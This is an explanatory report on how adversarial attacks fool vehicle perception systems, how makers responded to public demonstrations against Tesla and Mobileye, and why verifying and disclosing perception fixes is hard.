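# Verifying software fixes for adversarial attacks on vehicle perception

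## How perception attacks work and what a fix can change

A car that reads signs, keeps its lane or brakes for obstacles depends on a perception system, the sensors and software that turn camera, lidar, radar or ultrasonic signals into a description of the road. (Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses.) An adversarial attack deliberately changes what a sensor receives so that the perception system reaches a wrong result. The attacker does not have to break into the car's computers. A sticker on a traffic sign may be enough, and researchers have also used projectors, flickering lamps and lasers. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field's first five years, found 48 papers with new attacks on automated driving software, most of them aimed at perception.

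Perception attacks usually cause one of two errors. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds altering attacks, which make the system mistake one object for another. A system that reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign in effect makes both errors, since it misses the real sign and reports one that is not there.

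A manufacturer that learns of such a weakness can issue a fix, usually a software update. The manufacturer, an outside researcher or a regulator then has to verify that the fix works. The tests they should run depend on where the attack enters the system and which part the update changed.

### One stop sign, from light to brakes

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) divides perception into sensing, data processing, inference by learned models, and output. The output is a list of objects with positions, speeds and labels, which the planning software uses to steer and brake.

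Light from the sun or the headlights reflects off the sign into the camera, and the easiest attacks happen at this stage. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern placed in the scene to cause an error. Gupta and Passerone rate the skill needed for a patch attack as low, compared with medium for lidar attacks and medium to high for radar attacks. *SLAP* (Martinovic, 2020) uses a projector instead of print, so the attacker can switch the pattern on for one car and off again. Gupta and Passerone also describe reflective stickers that work only in headlight beams at night, so daylight tests don't cover them.

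A common type of image sensor has a rolling shutter, which exposes the picture row by row. A lamp or laser that pulses quickly adds light to only some rows, leaving stripes in the image. *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) traces this weakness to the sensor's readout. In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the stripes fell on the sign. The software that locates signs still found it almost as reliably as before, but the classifier, which assigns the sign's meaning, failed, so a tester who checked only whether the car had found a sign would have missed the problem.

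The next stage is image processing, where cameras use motion sensors to stabilise the picture. Sound can disturb those sensors and blur the image. Zhu and colleagues designed an adversarial patch that is harmless until that blur occurs, so a retest without the sound will show the car behaving normally even if the weakness remains.

The detector is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of parameters set during training. It processes each camera frame separately, drawing a box around the sign and attaching a label with a confidence score. Most published attack success rates give the share of frames in which the detector makes the intended error. Only about a quarter of the attack and defence evaluations that Shen and colleagues reviewed also measured what the vehicle did.

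A single missed detection doesn't decide whether a car stops, because a tracker links detections across frames and holds on to an object for a short time when the detector misses it. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed attacked stop signs on a real road, worked out how often four detectors recognised them at each distance, and fed those rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking. The attacks averaged about 45% success per frame, and the best exceeded 70%, yet the car never ran the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten runs for each combination. At 30 mph the car needed around 15 m to brake, and one of the attacked signs was still detected in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m, so the tracker already held it by the time the car had to brake. When the researchers redesigned the attacks around the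 braking distance, the violation rate rose by around 70%. Tracking can also help an attacker. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists an attack that disturbs only a few frames and causes a lasting tracking error.

Some production cars store the signs they detect by location. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They showed a sign to four stationary commercial cars for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars had kept the sign in memory. Ordinary tracking would have dropped it within about three seconds.

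With such a memory, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could register the sign, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once. Suppose there are *n* such moments and the attack succeeds with probability *p* at each, independently. The hiding attack then succeeds with probability *pⁿ*, and the appearing attack with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Over ten moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time per moment succeeds in only 35% of approaches, while an appearing attack that works 10% of the time succeeds in 65%. Successive frames resemble one another, so real figures will lie between these and the per-frame rate. Even so, the memory makes hiding harder and appearing easier, although hiding is commonly ranked as the more dangerous attack. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026), for example, treats hiding real objects from lidar as worse than adding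 false ones, because a missed obstacle is more likely to kill.

Fusion combines camera data with data from other sensors. Early fusion merges raw data, mid-level fusion merges features computed from each sensor, and late fusion compares finished results. Gupta and Passerone point out that early and mid-level fusion mix the streams before anyone can check them separately, so a disturbance in one sensor affects the combined data. Late fusion keeps the separate results available for comparison but may lose some of the benefit of joint reasoning. Other sensors give limited help with stop signs. Lidar measures depth and geometry, which can confirm that a plate stands at the roadside but reveals little about the word on it. Lidar is much more useful for obstacles, but an attacker can target it directly with laser pulses that produce false returns. These can add an object or remove one, as in *You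 Can't See Me* (2022), where the attacker needed no knowledge of the model that processes the data.

The planner and controller work from a list of detected objects, so a perception error reaches them as a missing or false entry in that list. *AdROD* (2026) sorts the outcomes at an attacked stop sign into a safe stop before the line, a marginal stop on or slightly over it, and a missed stop. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) measures the share of trials in which the vehicle stops for a sign that does not exist.

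Some cars combine these stages in an end-to-end design, in which a single network turns camera images directly into driving commands. Shen and colleagues described such designs in 2022 as fit only for demonstrations, but Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, now see an industry trend towards them. *AD²* (2026) defines an attack on such a system by the change it causes in the sequence of control commands. The system may have no separate sign detection to inspect, in which case the tester has to examine the car's behaviour instead.

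### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters, and can calculate which changes to an image push the output furthest towards an error. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's internals. One option is then a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds the attack on another model and tries it on the target. Two thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues reviewed assumed full knowledge of the model, and under a tenth assumed none. For a car on sale, no knowledge is the realistic assumption, because makers keep their sign-recognition software closed.

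A transfer attack, designed on one model and used against another, works only as far as the two share a weakness, and any retraining may change what they share. In a retest, the old sticker can therefore fail even though the retrained model is no harder to fool. An adaptive attack, redesigned with knowledge of the fix, tests whether the model has become harder to fool. Shen and colleagues found that only three of eight defence papers had tried one in any form.

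### Who is driving

Manufacturers' replies to such findings depend on who was responsible for driving. The usual scale comes from an engineering standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), and runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation under all conditions. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, holds the driver fully responsible up to and including Level 2. The SAE chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public handout, states that at these levels you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals". From Level 3 the system performs the complete driving task, though a Level 3 driver must still take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle needs no driver, but only within set conditions. The standard excludes systems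 that only warn about hazards, which automate no part of driving.

The maker of a driver-assistance feature can answer a stop-sign attack by saying that the driver should have stopped. This is a fair reply if the feature only displays a sign symbol on the dashboard. It is weaker if the car brakes hard for a false sign, because the driver behind never agreed to supervise the system. It doesn't apply to a driverless taxi, which has no driver to blame. Level 3 automation poses a different problem. The driver waits for a request to take over, but an attack that hides a sign may produce no request, since nothing in the system's output indicates that a sign is missing. NHTSA tells consumers that even the highest level of automation they can buy today requires their undivided attention, so most disputes about private cars begin with the driver.

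### What each kind of fix changes

Retraining on attacked images is the most direct response. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, give the formal version, adversarial training:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x'), y)$$

For each training image *x* with correct label *y*, adversarial training searches for the altered image *x′* that produces the largest error *L*, with no pixel value changed by more than ε. It then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce that error. The trained model resists the kind of change used in training, but changes larger than ε or of another kind may still fool it. Martinovic reports that this sort of training cut the effectiveness of projected attacks by up to 80%, a large gain that still leaves some attacks working. Shen and colleagues say that such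 methods lower the success rate of attacks but cannot eliminate the weakness.

Input filtering leaves the detector unchanged. It cleans images before they reach the detector, or rejects those that look manipulated. A filter tends to work best against the attacks its designers had in mind. Martinovic's projections, for example, got past a filter built to spot adversarial patches. Filtering also adds computing time in a system that has to process images as fast as the camera produces them.

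One form of input treatment, randomised smoothing, comes with a mathematical guarantee. The system classifies many copies of the image with random noise added and takes the most frequent answer. Yan and Yin give the radius within which no change can alter that answer:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here σ is the strength of the noise, *p_A* and *p_B* are the probabilities of the leading answer and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, *p_A* = 0.9 and *p_B* = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a sticker that shifts 400 of them by 0.5 each makes a change of size 10, measured the same way as the radius (the square root of the summed squares). The guarantee holds within the radius, but even this fairly small sticker is far outside it.

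Cross-checks compare one sensor with another, or a detection with its surroundings and its movement over time. They can reveal an attack but don't make the detector itself more reliable, so somebody still has to decide what the car does when two sensors disagree. The checks available also depend on the car's sensors. Gupta and Passerone list 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars on Waymo's current robotaxi, and no lidar on Teslas. An attacker can also try to satisfy the check. The same survey describes a lidar attack that compromises the fusion of camera and lidar data by keeping the false lidar data consistent with the camera image.

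Changing the tracking or memory rules takes little effort and sometimes works, but it can make one kind of attack harder and another easier. If the software accepts a sign after a single detection and remembers it, hiding attacks get harder and appearing attacks get easier. If it requires ten detections in a row, the reverse happens. A fix that passes at walking pace in a car park may also fail on a main road. In *AdROD*, a defence that relied on tracking the attacked sign had trouble at higher speeds because the sign appeared in too few frames for the defence to activate.

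Driver warnings do not change the perception system. A notice in the manual or on the screen leaves the driver to catch the error, so it can help only if there is a driver who has a reason to look at the road. Restricting operating conditions reduces exposure. For example, the maker might disable the feature at night or above a certain speed. The weakness remains wherever the feature still operates, and the owner loses part of what they paid for.

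New hardware can fix causes that software cannot. A camera that exposes all its rows at once has no row-by-row readout to exploit, but a software update cannot make an existing sensor work this way. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, or give them a fingerprint, so that false returns no longer match. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024), existing attacks can still succeed more than 35% of the time against industry-grade detectors when the lidar varies its timing. *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes a way around this defense, a high-frequency attack that removes objects without matching the lidar's timing. Later software struggles with this attack, according to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026), because the points that come out are close to random noise, with no structure left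 for rebuilding the scene.

### Why this is not an ordinary software bug

To fix an ordinary bug, an engineer corrects the faulty line and writes a test that failed before the correction and passes after it. Often the engineer can also explain why every input of that type will now work. A few perception fixes are like this. For example, a reviewer can read the line of code that makes a sign expire after 60 seconds.

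A learned model can fail even when its code runs exactly as written. When a detector misses a stop sign with a sticker on it, the error comes from the combined effect of the model's parameters, so engineers cannot trace it to a single wrong parameter.

No one can list all the inputs that cause the error. A sticker made of a ten-by-ten grid of black or white squares has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰, and distance, angle, weather and light add further variations. The boundary between inputs that produce right and wrong results is also irregular. In simulations of an altered stop sign under glare, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that small changes in the sun's height could greatly affect the result. A fix that passes a retest at 3 p.m. is therefore only weak evidence that it will work at 4 p.m.

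Retraining a model to fix one attack can also change how it responds to other objects, because the same parameters are used for every sign, vehicle and pedestrian. A training run meant to correct errors on stop signs with stickers can alter the response to a faded speed limit sign or a cyclist at dusk. The maker therefore needs a regression test, which checks that an update has not worsened what worked before, and the test has to cover objects unrelated to the attack.

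## Public demonstrations and how manufacturers answered

Between 2019 and 2025, four research projects demonstrated perception weaknesses using driver-assistance equipment that anyone can buy, and each team reported its findings to the manufacturers. Tesla received all four reports, and Mobileye, a camera supplier that Tesla used until 2016, received two. The manufacturers' replies matter for verification because a manufacturer that does not accept a weakness has no reason to issue a fix that outsiders could test.

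### Road stickers and remote steering, 2019

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by the Keen Security Lab of the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes three attacks on a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. In one, a conventional break-in, the team gained full control of the Autopilot computer over a wireless connection and steered the car with a gamepad. They could turn the wheel without limit when the car was parked or moving at high speed under cruise control, but only up to about 8 km/h just after a shift from reverse to drive.

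The other two attacks targeted perception. Tesla's automatic wipers rely on a neural network that scores camera images for rain. The team raised the score from 0.01 to 0.82 by altering an image digitally, and later triggered the wipers by showing a picture on a television outside the car. They then tried to stop the car from detecting a lane line, but this worked only with markings so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. Making the car detect a false lane was easier. When the team placed a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection, the car, which was steering itself, followed the false lane into the oncoming side of the road.

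The team suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and half-covered lines, which would make lines hard to hide. The same training might also make the network more likely to see a full line in a few fragments, though the team did not test this. Their report gives no success rate for the stickers, so if someone repeated the test on newer software and the stickers failed five times out of five, there would be no earlier rate to compare with that result.

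Tesla's fullest reply appeared in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*. A spokesperson said Tesla had fixed the steering weakness with security updates in 2017 and 2018, before the team reported this research. The spokesperson said the remaining findings depended on artificially altered surroundings and were "not a realistic concern", because the driver can override Autopilot at any time, and added that drivers could also set the wipers by hand. Tesla praised the work but paid no reward under its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders up to $15,000 for finding flaws.

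Tencent Keen Security Lab's break-in script worked on version 2018.6.1, and the lab confirms that Tesla closed this conventional security hole in version 2018.24. The report does not describe a retest. Tesla announced no change in response to the sticker and wiper attacks, so there was no fix to check. Although the perception attacks do not require a break-in, the team had used its access to feed test images into the network and read out the results. Closing the hole therefore removed a precise way for outsiders to measure whether lane recognition had improved.

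### A speed limit sign with a strip of tape, 2020

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the security company's test of a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with Tesla's first Autopilot hardware and Mobileye's EyeQ3 camera system. The researchers began with a transfer attack, designing stickers against their own sign classifier and then trying them on the cars. The stickers worked almost at once. The team then removed them one by one until only a two-inch strip of black tape remained. The strip lengthened the middle stroke of the 3 on a 35 mph sign and caused the car to display 85.

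The misreading affected the car's speed only if the driver double-tapped a lever to engage cruise control, which then took its set speed from the sign. McAfee describes the misreading as highly reproducible, though its main account gives no percentage, and says the system engaged every time the misreading occurred. MIT Technology Review wrote that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but McAfee's driver braked well before the car reached 85 mph.

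McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about its findings in the autumn of 2019. Both thanked the researchers, and neither had plans to change the existing platform. According to MIT Technology Review, Tesla acknowledged the findings and said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware, which owners cannot upgrade. Mobileye did not consider tricking the camera an attack. *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) reports Mobileye's response that such a sign could fool a human too, that the camera was there to assist a driver, and that autonomous cars would also use other data such as crowdsourced maps. None of these accounts describes a test of whether people misread the sign. McAfee remarked that many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it, which suggests that they still read 35.

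Mobileye also said that its more recent cameras handled these cases. McAfee tested one 2020 vehicle with the latest version and did not find the weakness, but called its testing "very limited". McAfee had arrived at the tape by searching for changes that fooled the EyeQ3, so only a new search on the newer camera could show whether it was harder to fool.

Loveday (2020) wrote in *Hackers Modify Speed Limit Sign To Trick Tesla First-Gen Autopilot* that Tesla seemed to have fixed the issue in newer cars. McAfee had said only that the newest Teslas had no Mobileye camera and did not appear to read traffic signs at all. The lack of sign reading protects a car from this attack only until the manufacturer adds that feature.

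### Projected people and half-second signs, 2020

Later that year, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel made a newer Tesla stop for a stop sign that was not there. *Phantom of the ADAS*, by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, defines a phantom as a flat image, projected or shown on a screen, that a driver-assistance system treats as a real object. The researchers first tested a Mobileye 630 Pro, which alerts the driver, and a Tesla Model X with hardware 2.5. The Tesla slowed from 18 to 14 mph for a pedestrian projected on the road, and in another test it followed projected lane lines towards oncoming traffic.

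A second round of demonstrations used Tesla's hardware 3. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues added a stop sign to nine frames of an advertisement, half a second in all, and played it on a 42-inch television in the road. Autopilot stopped the car. *Demo*, their short account, does not give the software version. The team measured a success rate only for detection, not for the driving demonstrations. With a screen two metres in front of the car, the Tesla detected every phantom sign that lasted longer than 0.42 seconds.

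Accounts differ even on how long the sign was shown. According to the project page of Nassi and colleagues, a sign shown for 125 milliseconds stopped the Tesla, but the demo paper gives 500 milliseconds. *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a Wired article reposted by Ben-Gurion University, attributes an eighth of a second (125 milliseconds) to the Mobileye device, so the project page may list the Mobileye figure for the Tesla by mistake. A tester who relied on the shorter figure could see a Tesla ignore the sign and wrongly conclude that the software had been fixed.

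The researchers wrote to both companies between May and October 2019. By their account in Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images*, Mobileye answered that there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw" and that the system had seen an image of a street sign, which was good enough. Tesla declined to comment on the behaviour of a car with a modified internal configuration. The researchers had switched on experimental stop-sign recognition, so Tesla's objection is fair for that early stop-sign test, which they left out of their paper for this reason. They said the change did not affect the braking for the pedestrian or the steering into the wrong lane. After the second round, Tesla wrote to them that Autopilot was only for a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel.

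Nassi and colleagues agree with Mobileye that phantoms are not bugs. They say no programmer could remove phantoms by adding a line of code, because nobody trained the detector to tell real objects from pictures of objects. Mobileye concludes that there is nothing to repair, while the researchers conclude that the repair has to go deeper than a line of code. They built a set of small networks that assess an object's light, context, surface and depth. In tests with seven sign detectors, it cut the attack success rate from between 81% and 99.7% to 0.01%. These are the researchers' own figures, and the detectors were not the ones in the Tesla.

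Tesla's Model X braked for the phantom pedestrian even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors could not have confirmed it. Nassi attributed this to a "better safe than sorry" policy and conceded that a car that ignored every object detected only by its camera would probably have some accidents. A fix that made the car ignore such objects would therefore need to be tested with real pedestrians whom the radar misses, as well as with phantoms.

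The researchers said that Tesla had removed the experimental stop-sign code from its firmware, but neither company announced a fix for phantoms. Only the team itself tested newer equipment, and the attack still worked on hardware 3. The team used a sign on a screen instead of the earlier projected pedestrian, so the test was not a strict repeat, but it is evidence that the newer hardware had not solved the problem.

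### Emergency lights, 2025

In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) started from 16 documented crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They recorded flashing lights with the front cameras of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and a car from an unnamed "manufacturer C", and with five dashboard systems from HP, Pelsee, AZDOME, Imagebon and Rexing. They ran four openly available detectors on the footage. In a 30-second recording of a Honda with emergency lights fitted, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off. With the lights on, the scores swung widely, and in three detectors they fell below 0.4 at times. The effect appeared mainly in the dark, and adding a tracker did not remove it.

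These results concern Tesla's camera but not its perception software, since the researchers had no access to the detector in the car. They say their findings may differ from what happened in the crashes, for which others had already identified driver distraction as a primary cause. They measured confidence scores but did not report a system-level attack success rate, meaning how often a car failed to brake.

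Tesla replied that it appreciated the information, but that adversarial changes to the environment fall outside its bug bounty programme. This reply addresses only attackers who use flashing emergency lights on purpose. The problem can also occur without an attacker, because police cars and ambulances use these lights every night. NHTSA replied that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights in some circumstances. The paper records no answer from manufacturer C or the five smaller makers.

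No manufacturer announced a change in response. Feldman and colleagues propose a fix that removes the glare and adds a retrained detector alongside the original. On two of the open detectors, it raised average confidence by 0.20 and the lower bound by 0.33. Keeping the original detector preserves its correct detections, but the added detector could also introduce false ones. Only Tesla could readily test whether the fix would help its cars.

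### The painted wall, 2025

In the best-known demonstration of that year, Mark Rober, who makes science videos for YouTube, filmed a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot driving through a foam wall painted to look like the road behind it. Others repeated the test with their own walls. In one repeat, which used Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software, a Model Y with hardware 3 did not stop for the wall, but a Cybertruck with the newer hardware 4 did.

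The repeats suggest that the result depends on the vehicle, but they don't show that a software update solved the problem. The two cars differed in body, camera position, computer and software version, and the wall was not the one in the original video. Any of these could explain the difference in results, as could a change in the light or a visible edge. Nobody ran the old and new software on the same car in front of the same wall. A few successful runs would not settle the question either, because a car that stops only half the time has a one-in-eight chance of stopping three times in a row.

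### How the cases ended

Leaving aside the painted wall, which nobody tested under comparable conditions, the findings ended as follows.

| Finding | Outcome | Who checked a change |
|---|---|---|
| Remote steering (Tencent Keen Security Lab) | Conventional flaw fixed | The researchers name the version with the fix, without describing a retest |
| Road stickers and wipers (Tencent Keen Security Lab) | Perception flaw disputed | Nobody, as Tesla announced no change |
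| Altered speed limit sign (McAfee) | Hardware superseded, flaw also disputed | McAfee, on one newer vehicle |
| Phantom signs and people (Nassi and colleagues) | Perception flaw disputed | The researchers, who could still fool newer hardware |
| Emergency lights, Tesla (Feldman and colleagues) | Outside the bug bounty programme | Nobody |
| Emergency lights, six other makers (Feldman and colleagues) | No public answer | Nobody |

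Only one finding has a publicly named fix, and in that case the attacker broke into a computer. Tesla could tie the fix to a version number, and the researchers could agree that the vulnerability was gone. Neither company published a before-and-after test for the perception findings. They may have run such tests internally, and Mobileye's statement about its newer cameras implies some work of this kind, but a regulator or buyer could not tell from the replies whether they had.

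### Can the driver override the error?

Tesla's main defence is that Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which the driver has to supervise, and this defence is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. The driver is a second observer who does not share the network's weaknesses. Ben-Gurion University's *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a reposted Ars Technica article, points out that most of the projected images would not have fooled a person. An attack on a supervised car therefore has to defeat both the software and the driver. The demonstrated attacks failed to do this, because McAfee's driver braked and the owner of the Model X took over when it followed the false lane lines, which the article describes as exactly what should happen.

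It is also unclear how far a manufacturer's duty extends. Enrique Dans, a professor of information systems quoted by FreightWaves, compared the road stickers to a booby trap and doubted that anyone could set a proper limit for such interference. Someone willing to alter an intersection could endanger human drivers too. Attacks can also depend on narrow conditions, as McAfee's did by requiring a double tap on the lever. Steve Povolny, who led the McAfee team, thought it unlikely that anyone would use the trick before cars became truly autonomous.

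Whether the driver can correct an error in time depends on how quickly it becomes dangerous. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, assume an average reaction time of 2.5 seconds. They studied OpenPilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to more than 300 vehicle models. It limits acceleration to 2 m/s² and braking to 3.5 m/s². These limits are not Tesla's, but they give a sense of scale. A car that misreads a 35 mph sign and accelerates from that speed at 2 m/s² reaches about 46 mph after 2.5 seconds. On a clear road an attentive driver can correct this, so the override argument largely holds for this kind of error.

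This argument is weaker for sudden braking. At 50 mph, a car braking at 3.5 m/s² loses about 20 mph before an average driver reacts. If the driver behind has the same reaction time, the gap between the cars shrinks by 11 metres in that time. If a half-second phantom caused the braking, it has already vanished, and the driver of the braking car has to decide whether to override a response to what may have been a real obstacle.

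Steering errors leave the least time to react. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a 3.6-metre lane, has 0.85 metres on each side. If a false lane line moves it sideways at one metre per second, it crosses the real line in under a second. Chen and colleagues tested errors of this kind in simulation, with the car travelling at 50 mph. They altered the network's output by amounts that earlier physical attacks had produced, rather than printing adversarial patches. Drivers and basic safety functions such as emergency braking sometimes prevented accidents better than a learned defence did. Attacks on steering remained hard to stop, though highly alert drivers did notably better.

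The simulated driver also watched the road throughout, and a lane departure warning could prompt him to steer back. A real driver might lack this help. In the Tesla that Tencent Keen Security Lab examined, the lane departure warning relied on the same lane recognition that the stickers fooled. A car following a false lane may therefore cross into oncoming traffic without a warning, because the system measures it as still in its lane. Chen and colleagues found a similar dependence in emergency braking, so they stress giving it an independent sensor.

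Real drivers also pay less attention than they would need to for the argument to hold. The drivers in the demonstrations knew that something was about to happen, so their quick reactions are weak evidence of how others would respond. In a 2019 survey cited in the Ben-Gurion University repost, nearly half of the drivers polled thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on, and 6% thought a nap acceptable. The emergency-vehicle crashes are stronger evidence than this survey of opinions, because they happened on the road and distraction removed the safeguard on which Tesla relies. A manufacturer can reasonably blame drivers for being distracted, but it can't also cite their attention as proof that the weakness is harmless.

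That argument does not apply to a driverless car, where other equipment has to take the driver's place. Charlie Miller, then head of autonomous vehicle security at the robotaxi company Cruise, told Wired that lidar would have defeated the billboard attack because it measures distance and does not use the picture. The researchers had not tested such cars, according to the Ben-Gurion University repost. Miller's reasoning is sound for phantoms, but lidar would not help with McAfee's sign, which was a real plate in the right place with the wrong number on it. For that, the car would need a map, as Mobileye suggested, and a rule for when roadworks make the map wrong and the sign is correct. The maker of a driverless car that relies on cameras alone would have to show that the perception software itself rejects the phantom.

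## How weaknesses are reported and published

Researchers who find a weakness in a product usually report it through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately and agree on how long it has to respond before they publish. For ordinary software, the finder sends a description and a demonstration, and the maker reproduces the failure and writes a fix. Both publish on an agreed day, often about 90 days after the first message. The finder can then install the new version and repeat the attack.

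Reports of perception weaknesses often receive an acknowledgement, after which outsiders hear nothing more. Two research projects published a count of the replies they received.

### How companies answered

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, studied lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane by steering it. Their attack, the Dirty Road Patch, uses an adversarial patch that looks like a stained road repair. They designed it to attack the open-source software OpenPilot and tested it on 80 scenarios taken from recorded drives. The patch pushed the car out of its lane in more than 97% of cases, on average within about 0.9 seconds, well before an average driver would react.

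In August 2020, the *Dirty Road Can Attack* team began notifying 13 companies that were developing lane centring. On its project page, the team reports that ten of them replied that they had started investigations, and that some met with the researchers. UC Irvine, where most of the researchers worked, gives the same count.

The other project tested whether lidar would detect objects that the camera missed. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) shaped objects such as traffic cones so that both sensors failed to detect them. By 18 May 2021 they had informed 31 companies developing or testing automated vehicles, and 19 had replied. The researchers said most of these were still investigating whether the attack affected them, but two days later UC Irvine said all 19 were investigating.

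The two projects' 44 reports drew 29 replies, though some companies may be counted in both. That is about two thirds, a respectable rate for unsolicited mail. But neither project page names a company that confirmed the weakness in its own product, ruled it out or released a fix. Some companies may have done so since without telling anyone outside.

The investigations took a long time partly because most recipients were reading about another company's software. Sato and colleagues had attacked OpenPilot and argued that other systems with a similar design would share the weakness. Cao and colleagues had attacked two open-source systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware, and said it was unclear whether other companies' vehicles were vulnerable. Attacks built for one of the four fusion algorithms in these systems worked on the others about 75% of the time, but the researchers considered two systems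 too few for a general conclusion. In ordinary disclosure, the finder shows a company its own product failing, but these recipients first had to recreate the attack on their own models to learn whether they were vulnerable.

The result of that exercise depends heavily on how strong an attack the company tries. Cao and colleagues' attack succeeded at least 91% of the time when they had full knowledge of the model. When they could observe only the model's outputs, it succeeded 9% of the time with similar computing time, about four hours. A company that tried only the weaker version could close the report and leave the weakness in place.

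Companies could also fairly object that nobody had shown the whole lane-centring attack on a real car. Sato and colleagues printed their adversarial patch at one-twelfth scale and showed that it misled the OpenPilot camera. In a separate test, they fed false lane data into the software of a moving Toyota Camry, which hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs. They never drove a car over a full-size patch, because they had no private test site and OpenPilot would not engage on the Camry below about 28 mph. A car maker with a test track could have completed the experiment more easily than the researchers could.

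A company that reproduced the failure would still have had no ready fix. Sato and colleagues tried five defences inside the lane-detection model, and none stopped the attack without harming normal driving. UC Irvine reports that the defences tried so far against the objects that fooled both sensors had cut the attack's success rate only to 66%.

A publication deadline puts little pressure on companies under these conditions. Sato and colleagues published a preprint in September 2020, about a month after they first reported the weakness to companies, and had already presented the idea as a conference poster. That left the companies very little time, although three months would hardly have been enough either. More time helps even less when a company denies the weakness, as Mobileye did with the phantoms that Nassi and colleagues reported.

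### Who owns the model and who owns the customer

Many car makers buy the camera, its chip and the trained model from a supplier. The supplier can retrain the model, but the car maker decides when an update reaches customers and how the car reacts to the model's output. Someone who reports a weakness to only one of them may reach a company that cannot fix it alone.

McAfee's altered speed limit sign is the clearest example of a weakness that involves both a carmaker and its supplier. Tesla was responsible for customers whose cars relied on Mobileye's camera, but it had not trained the camera's model and no longer used Mobileye as a supplier. McAfee said over 40 million vehicles had Mobileye cameras. Most were not Teslas, and if the same camera misread the sign in another brand of car, that brand's maker would have had to learn of it from Mobileye or the press.

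Mobileye now asks people who report a weakness to describe it, state the product and versions affected, and share what they know about existing attacks. It promises that a member of its security team will contact them to work on the problem. It also "does not allow public disclosure of any identified vulnerabilities" and gives no date after which they may publish, so its policy leaves out the public part of coordinated disclosure. Such a rule may not bind someone who bought a car and signed nothing, but a researcher who needs the supplier's cooperation has a reason to obey it.

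The requested version information can be hard to provide. A driver can usually find the car's software release in a menu, but the version of the neural network inside the camera may be known only to the supplier. The same network may also be used by several brands under different release numbers. Determining which cars received a fix therefore requires information from both the carmaker and the supplier.

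Part of verifying a fix is easier when the software is open source. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked the OpenPilot function that keeps a distance from the car ahead. They reported the weakness to OpenPilot's developer, Comma.ai, but their ethics statement does not give the outcome of that report. Because OpenPilot's code is public, anyone can install the versions from before and after a change and compare them.

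Responsibility is still divided when OpenPilot runs in another company's car. In the Camry test, OpenPilot steered, while Toyota's equipment handled emergency braking and collision warnings. The emergency braking activated in none of the ten collisions, and the warning sounded in five. Comma.ai could work on the steering and Toyota on the braking, so a report sent to only one of them would have described only part of the failure.

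### Identifiers, severity scores and bounties

Most of the software industry tracks weaknesses through CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number. An entry normally names the product, the affected versions and the flaw, so owners can check whether a particular version is affected. This works for a break-in route like the one Tesla closed in version 2018.24.

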